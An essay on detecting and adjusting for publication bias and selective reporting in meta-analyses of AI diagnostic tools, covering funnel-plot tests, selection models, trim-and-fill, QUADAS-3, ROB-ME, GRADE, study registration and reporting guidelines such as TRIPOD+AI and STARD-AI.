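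The asymmetry is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Most of the studies used public image collections, and accuracy differed between collections. Models tested on American data had an AUC about 0.10 higher than those tested on data from most other countries. If the collections also differ in size, the funnel could be lopsided even if no studies are missing. Some weak results were published, including a model with a sensitivity of 3%. Hanis and colleagues reasonably advised readers to interpret the results with caution, but the test can't measure how much too high the pooled accuracy might be.

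### How reviewers misread the tests

van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, surveyed 114 diagnostic reviews published between September 2011 and January 2012. Forty-one used a statistical test. Eighteen of these used Egger's test alone, and only 12 used the Deeks test. The median number of studies per analysis was 13. Egger's test was significant in 37% of the analyses that used it and the Deeks test in 7%, though the two groups covered different medical questions.

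Van Enst and colleagues applied both tests to the same 92 meta-analyses. The tests agreed on whether the result was significant in 66% of them, which was no better than chance. In the other 34%, a reviewer could have reversed the conclusion by switching tests.

There appears to be no similar survey limited to AI reviews. Individual examples show that the problems persist, but not how common they are. *Radiomics and artificial intelligence-based prediction of tumor response in digestive system neoplasm* applied Egger's test to three groups of studies on AI for endoscopy, which uses a camera to examine the gut:

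| Type of endoscopy | Estimated asymmetry (95% confidence interval) | P value | Reviewers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper digestive tract | −20.2 (−45.6 to 5.2) | 0.171 | Free of bias |
| Colonoscopy | −10.8 (−14.0 to −7.5) | Below 0.001 | Possible bias |
| Capsule (a swallowed camera) | −10.7 (−24.5 to 3.1) | 0.18 | Free of bias |

The estimated asymmetry is almost the same for the colonoscopy and capsule studies, and nearly twice as large for the upper digestive tract studies. The reviewers declared two groups free of bias only because their estimates were less certain. The P values and test statistics imply that each of those two groups had about eight studies.

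Reviewers who use the Deeks test make the same mistake. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, a review on a parasitic infection, reported P = 0.13 and concluded that missing studies were unlikely to have skewed its estimates. It gives the cut-off as 0.05 in the text and 0.10 in the funnel plot's caption. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status*, on a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, took non-significant results to mean that publication bias was unlikely, but a high P value doesn't measure that likelihood. *Application of CT and MRI images based on artificial intelligence* got P = 0.97 from 14 studies of cancer spreading to the lymph nodes, which doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that no studies are missing.

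*Application of artificial intelligence in non-invasive cardiovascular imaging for coronary artery disease* (Liu, Reis and colleagues, 2025) concluded that publication bias was unlikely because the P values were 0.04 for eight studies that counted patients and 0.05 for six that counted blood vessels. This misreads the test, since both values are below the usual 0.10 cut-off and point to asymmetry. The smallest of the eight studies had 50 patients and reported a sensitivity of 100%. It also tested different software from the others, so its good result could reflect chance, selection or a better tool. Liu, Reis and their two colleagues all work for Bayer, a drug company with a radiology business.

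Some reviewers have been more careful. *Artificial intelligence-based models in predicting acute exacerbations and diagnosing pediatric asthma* set a minimum of ten studies in advance and skipped the test where it had fewer. Where it ran the Deeks test, it found strong asymmetry (P < 0.001), which it described as possible publication bias or small-study effects. *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma*, on an eye cancer, also had too few studies for a test, but judged the funnel plot asymmetrical by visual inspection, which is no more reliable than a weak test when there are only a handful of points.

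Ten studies is a low minimum if results vary widely. Two of the reviews in van Enst and colleagues' survey asked for at least 20 studies with similar results, which few AI reviews have. A reviewer who runs the test should enter each study once, use the effective sample size, set the cut-off in the protocol, and report the slope with its confidence interval. For the tricuspid studies, a fair conclusion would be: "We found no clear relationship between study size and accuracy, but with eight studies and very different results, we could not have detected even a substantial bias." The review should follow that sentence with the number of abstracts, registered studies and unanswered emails that the search turned up, because they are direct evidence that results are missing.

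## Adjusting the pooled accuracy and rating confidence in it

A funnel plot can suggest that studies are missing, but it doesn't show how much the pooled accuracy would change if the reviewer had them. Several statistical methods can estimate a corrected figure. Each relies on an assumption about which results go unpublished, so the reviewer has to decide whether that assumption is believable. Because no formula can settle how much confidence readers should have in the pooled accuracy, the reviewer then has to judge that too.

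### Reported accuracy falls as studies get larger

*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, by Pouria Saidi, Gautam Dasarathy and Visar Berisha, examines software that tells people with a brain disorder from healthy volunteers. The paper lists 31 studies that used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease. Average accuracy (the share of people classified correctly) was 94% in the ten studies with fewer than 50 people, 90% in the 13 with 50 to 199 people, and 84% in the eight larger ones. All four studies that reported 100% accuracy had 60 people or fewer. In studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), average accuracy was 82% in the 11 studies with up to 110 people and 69% in the nine with more than 400.

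Learning theory predicts that a properly trained model's accuracy on new people will rise with the size of its training set, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it levels off. Researchers call this pattern a learning curve. It occurs because more examples help the model separate real signs of disease from quirks of particular patients.

Saidi and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting and publication bias, both of which inflate accuracy most in small studies. Part of the fall may also be real. A large study often combines patients from several hospitals and scanners, and these patients can be harder to classify than 40 people from one clinic. Saidi and colleagues' model has no term for this difference in patients.

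### A model of the published results

In the model, a team that studies n people observes this accuracy:

observed accuracy = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + chance error

- A is the limit, the accuracy that the field's models would approach with unlimited data.
- αn^β is the shortfall from having limited data. Both α and β are negative, so the term lowers accuracy considerably in a small study and hardly at all in a large one. A + αn^β is the true learning curve.
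- ζ/√n is the gain from overfitting to the test set, which happens when a team keeps adjusting its model after looking at the test results. Earlier theoretical work found that this gain can grow with √(t/n), where t is the number of times the team reuses the test set.
- The chance error follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation that also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A team publishes only if its observed accuracy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is lower for larger studies, because researchers are more willing to publish a large study whatever its result.

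The first set of values in Saidi and colleagues' simulations shows how these pieces can reverse the trend. It has a limit of 78%. The table assumes, for illustration, that the better half of the teams publish at each sample size:

| People in the study | True accuracy | Added by overfitting | Added by selective publication | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.7% | 6.4 points | 5.6 points | 83.7% |
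| 200 | 75.8% | 3.2 points | 2.8 points | 81.8% |
| 1,000 | 77.3% | 1.4 points | 1.3 points | 80.0% |

True accuracy rises by almost 6 points while published accuracy falls by almost 4, so an ordinary regression line through the published results would slope in the wrong direction.

Saidi and colleagues use truncated regression instead. It treats the published results as the upper part of a normal distribution and looks for the complete distribution whose upper part matches them. If all results have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and teams publish only those above γ, then

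average published result = μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (γ − μ)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ is the area to the left of z. When the threshold equals the true mean, the fraction is about 0.80, which produced the 4.5-point excess in the earlier example with a true sensitivity of 80%.

In that example, a reviewer can work backwards from the published average of 84.5% and the standard error of 5.7 points to estimate the true sensitivity. The formula gives 80% if the reviewer assumes the correct threshold of 80%, about 82% for a threshold of 78%, and about 83.5% for a threshold of 76%.

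The threshold is normally unknown, but the spread of the published results helps to estimate it. Cutting off the lower half of a normal distribution narrows it, so the published results in the example would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.7. Saidi and colleagues fit the average and the spread together, using the lowest accuracy reported at neighbouring sample sizes as the threshold. They also prove that the true curve can be recovered without knowing the threshold if there are enough published results at each sample size.

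### How well the model works

Saidi and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. In one experiment, they generated results for 100 imaginary teams at sample sizes from 20 to 1,000, deleted the results below a threshold and applied the method to the rest. They did this with seven sets of values, and the estimated curve lay close to the true one every time.

This shows that the calculation works when the model is correct, since the data came from the model. In a second, harder experiment, twenty teams trained real classifiers on artificial data, and each made the common mistake of choosing its features from all the data before setting aside 30% for testing. The method again came close to the true curve. But every team was working on the same problem, and in a real field the patients, scanners and definitions of disease differ.

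The third experiment used published studies, and Saidi and colleagues compared three of the estimated limits with later, larger studies:

| Task (patients against healthy people) | Estimated limit (95% confidence interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease from brain scans | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91%, with 85,721 scans |
| Schizophrenia from brain scans | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80%, with 1,100 people |
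| Autism from brain scans | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75%, with 1,026 people |
| ADHD from brain scans | 59% (50% to 68%) | None given |
| Alzheimer's disease from speech | 79% (75% to 83%) | None given |
| Other cognitive impairment from speech | 76% (71% to 86%) | None given |
| Autism from several kinds of data | 72% (65% to 77%) | None given |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The journal *Patterns* published the paper in April 2025 with the same model and the same three experiments.

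The Alzheimer's result fits well. The schizophrenia study falls inside the interval but 7 points above the central estimate. Chance can't explain that gap, because under the model the standard deviation for a study of that size is at most 1.5 points. Either the limit is higher than 73% or the large study itself overestimates accuracy.

For autism, the large study falls 5 points below the bottom of the interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that its developers could still improve their model. That may be true, but the same explanation could be given for any large study that fell short, so accepting it makes the comparison a weak test of the method.

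The limit itself may be too high. The method estimates five quantities from only 17 studies. Among the four with more than 200 people, one with 252 reported 91% and one with 640 reported 90%. The model treats large studies as nearly free of bias, so these two probably influenced the limit strongly. A flaw that inflates results in large studies as much as in small ones would also inflate the limit. Leakage can do this, for example when a scanner's settings reveal which people are patients.

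The second autism estimate adds to the doubt. Its interval includes the 75% from the large study and doesn't overlap with the first estimate's interval. The two estimates needn't agree, because one set of studies used brain scans and the other used several kinds of data. Still, a reader would draw very different conclusions from each about how well software can detect autism.

### One curve for a whole field

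Saidi and colleagues assume that a single learning curve describes the average performance of all the models in a field. *Machine learning for medical imaging* cites some support for treating different algorithms alike: in a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets, the best methods did not differ significantly. But those classifiers were tested on the same data, whereas published studies usually have different patients.

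One ADHD study with 929 people reported an accuracy of 54%, and another with 1,177 people reported 90%. Under the model, chance would move either result by only about 1.6 percentage points, so one curve can't account for both. Real differences between studies also widen the spread of published results, which hides the narrowing that the method uses to detect missing results.

The data are also sparse, since the 31 Alzheimer's studies have 25 different sample sizes, 20 of which occur only once. The proof that the method works requires many results at each size, and spread can't be measured from a single result.

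After allowing for sample size, Saidi and colleagues also removed roughly the lowest tenth of the results for each task as outliers. If the results follow a normal distribution, the remaining ones can still give the right answer. But the removed studies are direct evidence that some teams publish weak results, which contradicts the assumption of a strict publication threshold.

For these reasons, the estimated limits are better as a warning than as a replacement for a pooled figure. The ADHD limit of 59%, with an interval that reaches down to chance, is a good reason to distrust a published average of 76%, but it doesn't establish that the true figure is 59%. The method also estimates overall accuracy, while a review needs sensitivity and specificity. All the studies compared patients with healthy people, but doctors more often have to distinguish one illness from another, which is harder.

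Most reviews of AI tools have too few studies for this method. A reviewer can instead report the largest studies separately. For Alzheimer's disease, the eight largest studies averaged 84% accuracy, compared with 90% for all 31. The lower figure comes from the results that chance and selection distort least, but it isn't a corrected estimate, because large studies have biases too.

### Assuming that a given share of studies is missing

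In a selection model, the reviewer assumes that some share of studies is unpublished, specifies what kind of result is more likely to be published, and calculates what the pooled accuracy would be under those assumptions. Repeating this with larger and larger shares shows how sensitive the conclusion is to missing studies.

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Listening for OSA Diagnosis*, applied this to software that uses overnight sound recordings to detect obstructive sleep apnoea (OSA), a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They pooled 41 models from 16 studies and found a sensitivity of 90.3% (95% credible interval 86.9% to 93.1%) and a specificity of 86.7% (83.1% to 89.7%). A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

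They then recalculated the summary curve, which shows how sensitivity trades off against specificity across the studies. They assumed in turn that 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of studies were unpublished, and tried four rules for which studies get published. Under three of the rules, the chance of publication depended on sensitivity, specificity or the diagnostic odds ratio. Under the fourth, it depended on a mixture of sensitivity and specificity determined by the data.

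The summary curve and the area under it hardly changed in any of these scenarios. Tan and colleagues concluded that their findings would hold even if most studies were unpublished.

That conclusion is too strong. If 60% of studies were unpublished, there would be 24 unpublished studies and 16 published ones. If the unpublished studies had an average sensitivity of 80%, the average for all 40 would be about 84%, not 90%. Assuming that more studies are missing doesn't show how much their results differ from the published ones.

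Selection models of this kind usually estimate the difference from the published studies, mainly by checking whether the less precise ones report better results. A funnel plot shows the same pattern, which is hard to detect when there are few studies and their results vary, so the model may find almost no link between a study's result and its publication. Without that link, the summary curve does not change, whatever share of studies the reviewer assumes is missing.

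Even when the curve stays steady, missing studies can move the pooled result to a different point on it, so that the review overstates sensitivity and understates specificity, which matters to patients. In their text, Tan and colleagues describe only the curve and the area under it.

The reviewers could have looked for direct evidence of the missing studies, but they excluded conference abstracts and anything else without a full, peer-reviewed article. A few abstracts with usable results would have been more informative about those studies than the four scenarios were.

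Selection models are still worth running because they can show that a conclusion is fragile, for example if the pooled sensitivity drops from 90% to 80% when the reviewer assumes that a fifth of studies are unpublished. A small change is much weaker evidence that the conclusion is robust. The reviewer should report the sensitivity and specificity in each scenario as well as the curve, and say what the model assumes about the unpublished results.

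### Trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill, an older and simpler method, assumes that a funnel plot would be symmetrical if no studies were missing. It removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side of the plot, estimates the centre from the rest, then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side. Finally, it pools the real and invented studies.

Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *An updated systematic review of radiomics in osteosarcoma*, applied this method to studies of software that predicts from MRI scans how well a bone cancer will respond to chemotherapy. The arithmetic is the same as for diagnostic software. Four studies with 115 test patients gave a pooled diagnostic odds ratio of 28.8 (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 81.0). The method estimated that two studies were missing, and adding them lowered the odds ratio to 20.5 (7.8 to 54.1).

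The drop of nearly 30% in the odds ratio exaggerates the change in accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, an odds ratio of 28.8 would correspond to about 84% for each, and 20.5 to about 82%.

The adjusted confidence interval is also slightly narrower than the original, although the adjustment added no patients. Its upper end is 6.9 times its lower end, compared with 7.9 times for the original. The calculation treats the two invented studies as real data, so the interval is too narrow.

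Four studies are too few to judge whether a funnel plot is symmetrical. If the plot is asymmetrical for a reason other than missing studies, trim-and-fill corrects for a bias that doesn't exist.

Zhong and colleagues used the method reasonably. They rated the evidence as weak and didn't present the lower figure as the true one. A reviewer who runs trim-and-fill should report the adjusted figure in the with-and-without analyses, not in the abstract.

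Trim-and-fill and the more sophisticated methods use only the published results, which could come from very different sets of completed studies. The 16 sleep apnoea studies might be the only ones completed, or there might be 24 more unpublished studies with a sensitivity of 80%. Choosing between these possibilities requires an assumption. Only an abstract, a register entry, a regulator's summary or an email from an author can add information about a missing study.

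### What the QUADAS tools cover

Reviewers also use checklists to rate how trustworthy the evidence is. The best known for diagnostic studies is QUADAS. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2023), a chapter of Cochrane's diagnostic handbook, recommends the second version, QUADAS-2. With it, two reviewers judge each included study in four areas: how researchers selected the patients, how they ran the test under evaluation, how good the reference standard was, and whether they tested and analysed everyone properly.

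QUADAS-2 covers one kind of selective reporting directly, with a question on whether researchers fixed the threshold in advance. It has no question on how many models they tried, and it can't account for missing studies because reviewers complete it only for studies in the review. Reviewers could therefore rate every study at low risk of bias and still report a badly inflated pooled accuracy.

Many reviews of AI tools haven't done even this much. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 reviews published up to the end of 2020, though its abstract gives the number as 50. Thirty-six of the 48 assessed the quality of their included studies, and 27 used QUADAS-2.

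The reviews that did use the risk-of-bias tool rated 423 studies. Of these, 57% had a high or unclear risk of bias in how researchers selected patients, and 26% in how they ran the AI test. Some of the "unclear" ratings may reflect poor reporting rather than poor methods. Jayakumar and colleagues called for a version of the tool designed for AI. Their audit covers only the quality of included studies, so it doesn't show how many of the 48 reviews considered missing studies. Reviewers may also have become more careful since 2020.

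The current version of the tool, *QUADAS-3*, appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, now recommends this version for systematic reviews. Cochrane's July 2023 chapter predates it.

The most useful change for AI is that reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate instead of each study. A paper may report one result for a model the team fixed in advance and another for the best of 30 models tested on the same patients. Under QUADAS-2, both results usually shared one rating, but now they can be rated separately. The four areas reviewers assess are now participants, index test (the test under evaluation), target condition and analysis. Reviewers also begin by describing the ideal study for their question, which for an AI tool would test a finished model on new patients from the place where doctors intend to use it.

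QUADAS-3 still judges only results that a reviewer has. For selection within a study, reviewers can add questions of their own. Reitsma and colleagues advise wording each question so that "yes" means a low risk of bias, and covering only one issue at a time. That advice was for QUADAS-2, but it works equally well here. For AI tools, reviewers could ask:

- Did the team choose its featured model without using the test patients' results?
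- Did the team report every model that it ran on the test patients?
- Did the team choose how to divide the data before it saw any results?

The protocol should specify how to answer the form's questions when a paper doesn't report the needed information, which will happen often. Reitsma and colleagues suggest first trying the form on at least five varied papers so that the two reviewers can settle differences in how they read the questions.

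### ROB-ME for missing evidence

Reviewers use ROB-ME, a tool developed by Page, Sterne and colleagues, to judge the risk of bias from missing results in a whole meta-analysis. QUADAS does not cover this risk. Reviewers first list the eligible studies they know about and mark which ones supplied a result for the meta-analysis. For each missing result, they ask whether it is probably missing because it was unfavourable. They then consider whether there may be other studies their search couldn't find, and rate the meta-analysis as having a low risk of bias, some concerns or a high risk.

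ROB-ME was designed for studies of treatments, so it needs some adaptation. Diagnostic accuracy studies rarely have a P value that marks a result as unfavourable, so reviewers of AI tools should decide in advance what would count as unfavourable, such as a sensitivity below that of radiologists or below the level a hospital would accept.

The list of gaps needs no adaptation and suits AI reviews particularly well. The digital pathology review pooled 48 of its 100 studies, so its list would have had 52 gaps before counting any unpublished work. Unmatched conference abstracts, completed studies on a register and studies whose authors didn't reply also belong in the list.

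ROB-ME rates the risk of bias from missing evidence but does not correct the pooled accuracy. That is a strength when the data can't support a correction, but the rating should come with the list of studies that have no usable result. "Some concerns" is much more informative to a reader who can see that the list has 15 studies.

### GRADE and the overall rating

Many reviews end with a GRADE rating, which expresses certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from well-designed diagnostic accuracy studies starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, indirectness (patients or settings that don't match the question), inconsistent results, imprecision and publication bias.

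GRADE fits diagnostic reviews better than ROB-ME does because it has separate guidance for them. *GRADE guidelines*, by Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues, covers study design, risk of bias and indirectness for test accuracy. Reviewers can also rate sensitivity and specificity separately, which matters because missing studies may inflate only one of them.

Publication bias is the weakest part of the rating system for this purpose. Reviewers usually rate it "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and in diagnostic reviews they often base the rating on a funnel-plot test. "Undetected" can therefore mean either that a thorough search found no sign of bias or that a test on only eight studies had little chance of detecting it.

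The sleep apnoea review shows how generous these ratings can be. Tan and colleagues rated the evidence as high quality overall, although they had excluded abstracts and relied on the selection model to check for publication bias. A reviewer could reasonably have lowered the rating for indirectness alone. Tan and colleagues propose the software for screening large numbers of people, but 13 of the 16 studies recruited patients from hospital sleep clinics. Sensitivity was also about 16 points higher in groups where most people had sleep apnoea than in groups where few did, so it could be lower in the general population.

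For AI tools, it makes sense to lower the rating for publication bias when both the search has found a substantial number of studies without usable results and a plausible difference in those results would change the conclusion. If the pooled sensitivity is 95%, a hospital needs 85%, and only three small abstracts lack usable results, there is no need to lower the rating.

Reviewers should also avoid counting the same fault twice. Featuring the best of many models is a risk-of-bias problem. If reviewers have already lowered the rating because most studies did this, they should lower it again for publication bias only if whole studies or results are also missing.

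### Wording the conclusion

Reviews often mention publication bias in general terms. In their review of tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, Bašković and Pogorelić write that selective reporting "almost certainly" affects the field and should "temper confidence in the published performance figures". This warning is fair, but a doctor can't tell from it whether to read a reported sensitivity of 95% as 94% or 80%.

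A review can be more specific without claiming to know the missing results. Suppose that a review pools 14 studies and finds a sensitivity of 88%, and that its authors decided in advance that a useful tool would need at least 85%. Their search also found 15 eligible studies without usable results. The conclusion could read:

Across 14 studies, the software detected 88% of people with the disease (95% confidence interval 84% to 91%). We could not include 15 other known studies: nine conference abstracts with too little information and six completed registered studies with no reported results. If sensitivity in those studies was 5 percentage points lower on average, the overall figure would be about 85%. If it was 10 points lower, the figure would be about 83%, which is below our minimum for clinical use. The confidence interval does not account for these missing studies. In seven of the 14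 included studies, the researchers chose their model using the test patients, which probably inflated the results. We therefore have low certainty that the software meets the minimum.

The two alternative figures weight every study equally. Averaging 14 studies at 88% and 15 at 83% gives 85.4%, and replacing 83% with 78% gives 82.8%. The review's methods section should state that the gaps of 5 and 10 points are assumptions. The GRADE rating drops from high to low because the reviewers lowered it once for risk of bias and once for publication bias.

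If reviewers find no missing studies, they should list where they searched and avoid writing that there was "no publication bias". They could write: "We found no unpublished studies in Embase, two conference programmes and the trial registers. Most studies of this kind use stored scans and are never registered, so we could not have found any that went unreported."

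## Registering and reporting studies so that weak results stay visible

A reviewer who finds 15 studies without usable results can list them but often can't recover the missing results. The people who run, publish and fund studies can prevent such losses, especially if they act before anyone has seen an accuracy figure.

### The order of work for a study team

The team starts with a protocol, a dated plan that it writes before running any model on the test patients. For an AI tool, the plan should name the primary model (or a rule for choosing it from the training data), the threshold, the measure of accuracy and the test patients. A team might write, "We will choose the model with the highest cross-validated AUC in the training data, set its threshold to give 90% sensitivity there, and report sensitivity and specificity per patient for all eligible scans taken at Hospital B in 2025." This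 prevents the team from choosing whichever threshold, subgroup or measure looks best afterwards. A team can evade it by being vague ("we will compare several machine-learning models") or by writing the plan after the analysis, because with stored scans, outsiders can't tell when the team first ran its model.

The team then registers the study by posting the plan on a public register that records the date. Registration leaves a trace of the study even if the team never publishes. A team can still register late, or register several slightly different plans and cite the one that fits the results. It can also leave a registered study unpublished, and most teams in the earlier count of AI studies had published nothing after three years. To make late registration harder to hide, the entry should state who has already had access to the test patients' data.

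The next step is a locked test set, which the team uses once. Ideally somebody outside the modelling team, such as a hospital data manager, holds the true diagnoses and scores the team's predictions, so the team cannot pick the best of many models on the test patients. In the earlier example with 120 test patients, even two secret extra attempts would raise the reported AUC by 0.015 to 0.034 on average.

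Leakage can spoil a locked test set even if no one looks at the results. Many teams balance their data by oversampling, which adds copies or synthetic versions of the rarer kind of patient. If they do this before separating the test patients, near-copies of those patients end up in the training data. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026), a preprint, cites work in which this error raised the AUC by up to 0.34 and produced AUCs as high as 0.90 on random data. Choosing features before the split added up to 0.15. Teams should therefore separate the test patients before processing any data.

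Developers train language models on vast amounts of openly available data, so Suh and colleagues question whether test data are independent of the training data. Unpublished cases collected after training ended are safer to test on than a public dataset.

After the test, the team should report every model it ran on those patients, including the ones it abandoned. This prevents selective reporting unless the team decides that its early versions don't count as models. A log that the software writes automatically is harder to trim than a table typed up at the end. Promised supplements also need checking. *Towards reproducible radiomics research* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2023) examined 257 radiomics papers and found two that said a model was in the supplement when it wasn't.

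Finally, the team should release the two-by-two tables, the code and a file listing each patient's diagnosis and model score, so that reviewers don't have to request them. Teams can evade this step with broken links, empty folders or incomplete code. Of the 20 papers in the same sample that linked to code, one supplied only pseudocode, an outline that a computer can't run.

Privacy is a weaker reason for withholding predictions than for withholding scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access* reports that Tobias Penzkofer of the Charité hospital in Berlin said at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth. A full patient record contains 50 to 105 bits, and researchers can reconstruct a face from a head CT. A row with a diagnosis and one score to two decimal places has fewer than 8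 bits, and the score means little to anyone who doesn't have the scan.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should state. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies that build or test models for diagnosis or prognosis. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts TRIPOD+AI to language models.

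| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Say where it is, "or state that a protocol was not prepared" | The same, but only for evaluations in healthcare settings |
| Registration | Give the register and number, or say that the study was not registered | The same, with the same restriction |
| Threshold | Explain "how the thresholds were identified" (only for studies that develop a model) | Explain it for classification and forecasting tasks |
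| Choice between versions | Describe "all model building steps" for each approach (only for studies that develop a model) | Describe "prompt design, curation, and selection", and the data used to develop the prompts |
| Test data | Give the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis | Give the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and in evaluation |
| Data and code | State whether each is available | State whether each is available |

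A paper can meet the first two items by stating that it had no protocol and no registration. This saves reviewers from guessing, but it doesn't prevent selection. Neither checklist has an item for reporting how many models the team ran on the test patients, or for reporting all of their results. According to TRIPOD+AI's glossary, test patients should play no part in training, tuning or choosing a model, but the checklist covers only how the authors used and divided their data.

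TRIPOD+AI's item on thresholds also does not apply to studies that only test an existing model. A hospital evaluating a tool it bought can use its own patients' results to choose a threshold that makes the tool look good, without violating that item.

The restriction in TRIPOD-LLM matters because many studies of language models only run them on stored cases, and the guideline does not call for a protocol or registration for these studies. It does call for results on "pre-specified metrics", but without a dated protocol a reader can't check which metrics the team specified in advance.

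*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds items to *STARD 2015*, a list of 30 items for any diagnostic accuracy study. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a guideline for summaries of systematic reviews, the 2015 items include the cut-off for a positive result, the handling of missing test data, and accuracy estimates with confidence intervals. The 2021 protocol for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that the 2015 list didn't address the problems AI raises. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the length of STARD-AI may discourage people from using it.

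Conference abstracts have shorter reporting checklists than full papers. STARD for Abstracts has 11 items and TRIPOD+AI's checklist for abstracts has 13, and both include a registration number. Abstracts often leave items out. The average AI abstract at the 2019 European Congress of Radiology covered about half the items, and only 8 of the 51 pathology abstracts that McGenity and colleagues examined gave accuracy estimates with their margin of error.

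An abstract could meet every item on TRIPOD+AI's list and still report only an AUC, which a reviewer can't turn into a two-by-two table. Conferences could solve this by adding boxes to their submission forms for the table's four counts, the threshold, the registration number and the number of models tried. The boxes needn't count towards the word limit, and the conference could publish their contents alongside the abstract.

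### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods before the results exist. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the team finds, provided the team follows the plan.

Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, the radiologist who led the study of 257 radiomics papers, recommended this format at the 2026 ECR as a partial answer to the shortage of negative results. The argument, AuntMinnieEurope reported, was that teams have no reason to chase positive findings if the result doesn't affect publication. Speakers also complained that journals reject replication studies because they aren't novel. The format is not widely used in radiology, so the field has little experience to judge it by.

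Most of the evidence on imaging studies suggests that authors hold back more weak results than editors do. A registered report might still help, because an author with a guaranteed place in a journal has a better reason to finish writing up a mediocre result. But the journal can't force anyone to finish, so it should publish a list of accepted study plans and mark those that authors withdrew.

Stored scans make the format harder to apply, because a team may already have analysed them. The journal could require the final test to use scans that haven't been taken yet, or scans from a hospital that will release them only after acceptance. Either option would take longer than a conventional retrospective study but much less time than a new trial.

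### Public challenges and hidden test sets

In a public challenge, an organiser releases training cases and keeps the diagnoses of the test cases secret. Teams send in their predictions or their software, and the organiser scores every entry the same way. Entrants can't choose the test patients or the performance measure. If the organiser publishes the full ranking, weak results appear in the same table as the winner's.

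Entrants have an incentive to submit as many entries as possible. If the organiser returns a score each time, entrants can gradually fit their models to the hidden cases. In the theoretical work mentioned earlier, the gain from reusing a test set can grow with the square root of the number of attempts, so 100 entries could bring ten times the gain of one. Organisers can limit the number of entries per team, but a team may register under several names. A better safeguard is a second hidden set that the organiser uses only once, after entries close.

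The winning score will still be too high on average, like that of any model picked as the best of many. A larger test set reduces this error. With 100 equally good entries and correlated errors, the winner's AUC would be too high by about 0.045 on 120 test patients and 0.016 on 1,000. A reviewer should therefore prefer the winner's result on new patients and treat the ranking as evidence of how widely the entries varied.

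A hospital group or public body could also run a permanent hidden test set without a competition, scoring any product that a manufacturer submits. Weak results would stay visible only if it published every score. If manufacturers could withdraw a product after seeing its score, the public list would have the same bias as the journals.

### Whether guidelines have changed practice

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) covers 421 imaging studies that earlier reviewers had scored against CLAIM, a checklist first published in 2020. The median study reported 68% of the applicable items. At least half of the studies omitted the registration number, access to the protocol, the reasoning behind the sample size, and estimates of diagnostic accuracy with their precision. These are some of the most important items for detecting selective reporting.

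Compliance was higher after CLAIM appeared than before, but it showed no upward trend from 2020 onwards. It did not differ significantly between journal articles, preprints and conference papers, which gives reviewers another reason not to exclude full conference papers.

Reviews from 2026 found similar gaps in registration. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, which covers inflammation around dental implants, found that none of its included studies reported a registration or an accessible protocol. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, only 2 of the 34 imaging studies reported a registration. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, which covers prognosis in lung disease, found that its 13 studies reported 54% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average. Protocols,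 registration and code were among the poorly reported items. Some of the reviewed studies may predate the guidelines.

Authors' own checklists are not a reliable measure of what they reported:

| Study | How many papers supplied a completed checklist or score | What independent readers found |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging* (2024) | 12 of 118 papers that cited CLAIM | They confirmed 81% of the claimed items on average |
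| *Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* | 7 of 117 radiomics papers | They confirmed a median of 81% of the items |
| Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR guideline for radiomics* | 26 of 45 papers that used the CLEAR checklist for reporting | Average adherence was 66%, while the authors' own median was 91% |

Of the 118 papers that cited CLAIM, 70 mentioned adhering to it but supplied no checklist. In the CLEAR study, the number of checklist items that fewer than half of the papers met rose from 3 to 15 after experts checked them. Most of those 15 items concerned open science. Only about 2% of the radiomics literature had adopted the CLEAR checklist, so the researchers who used it were probably more careful than most.

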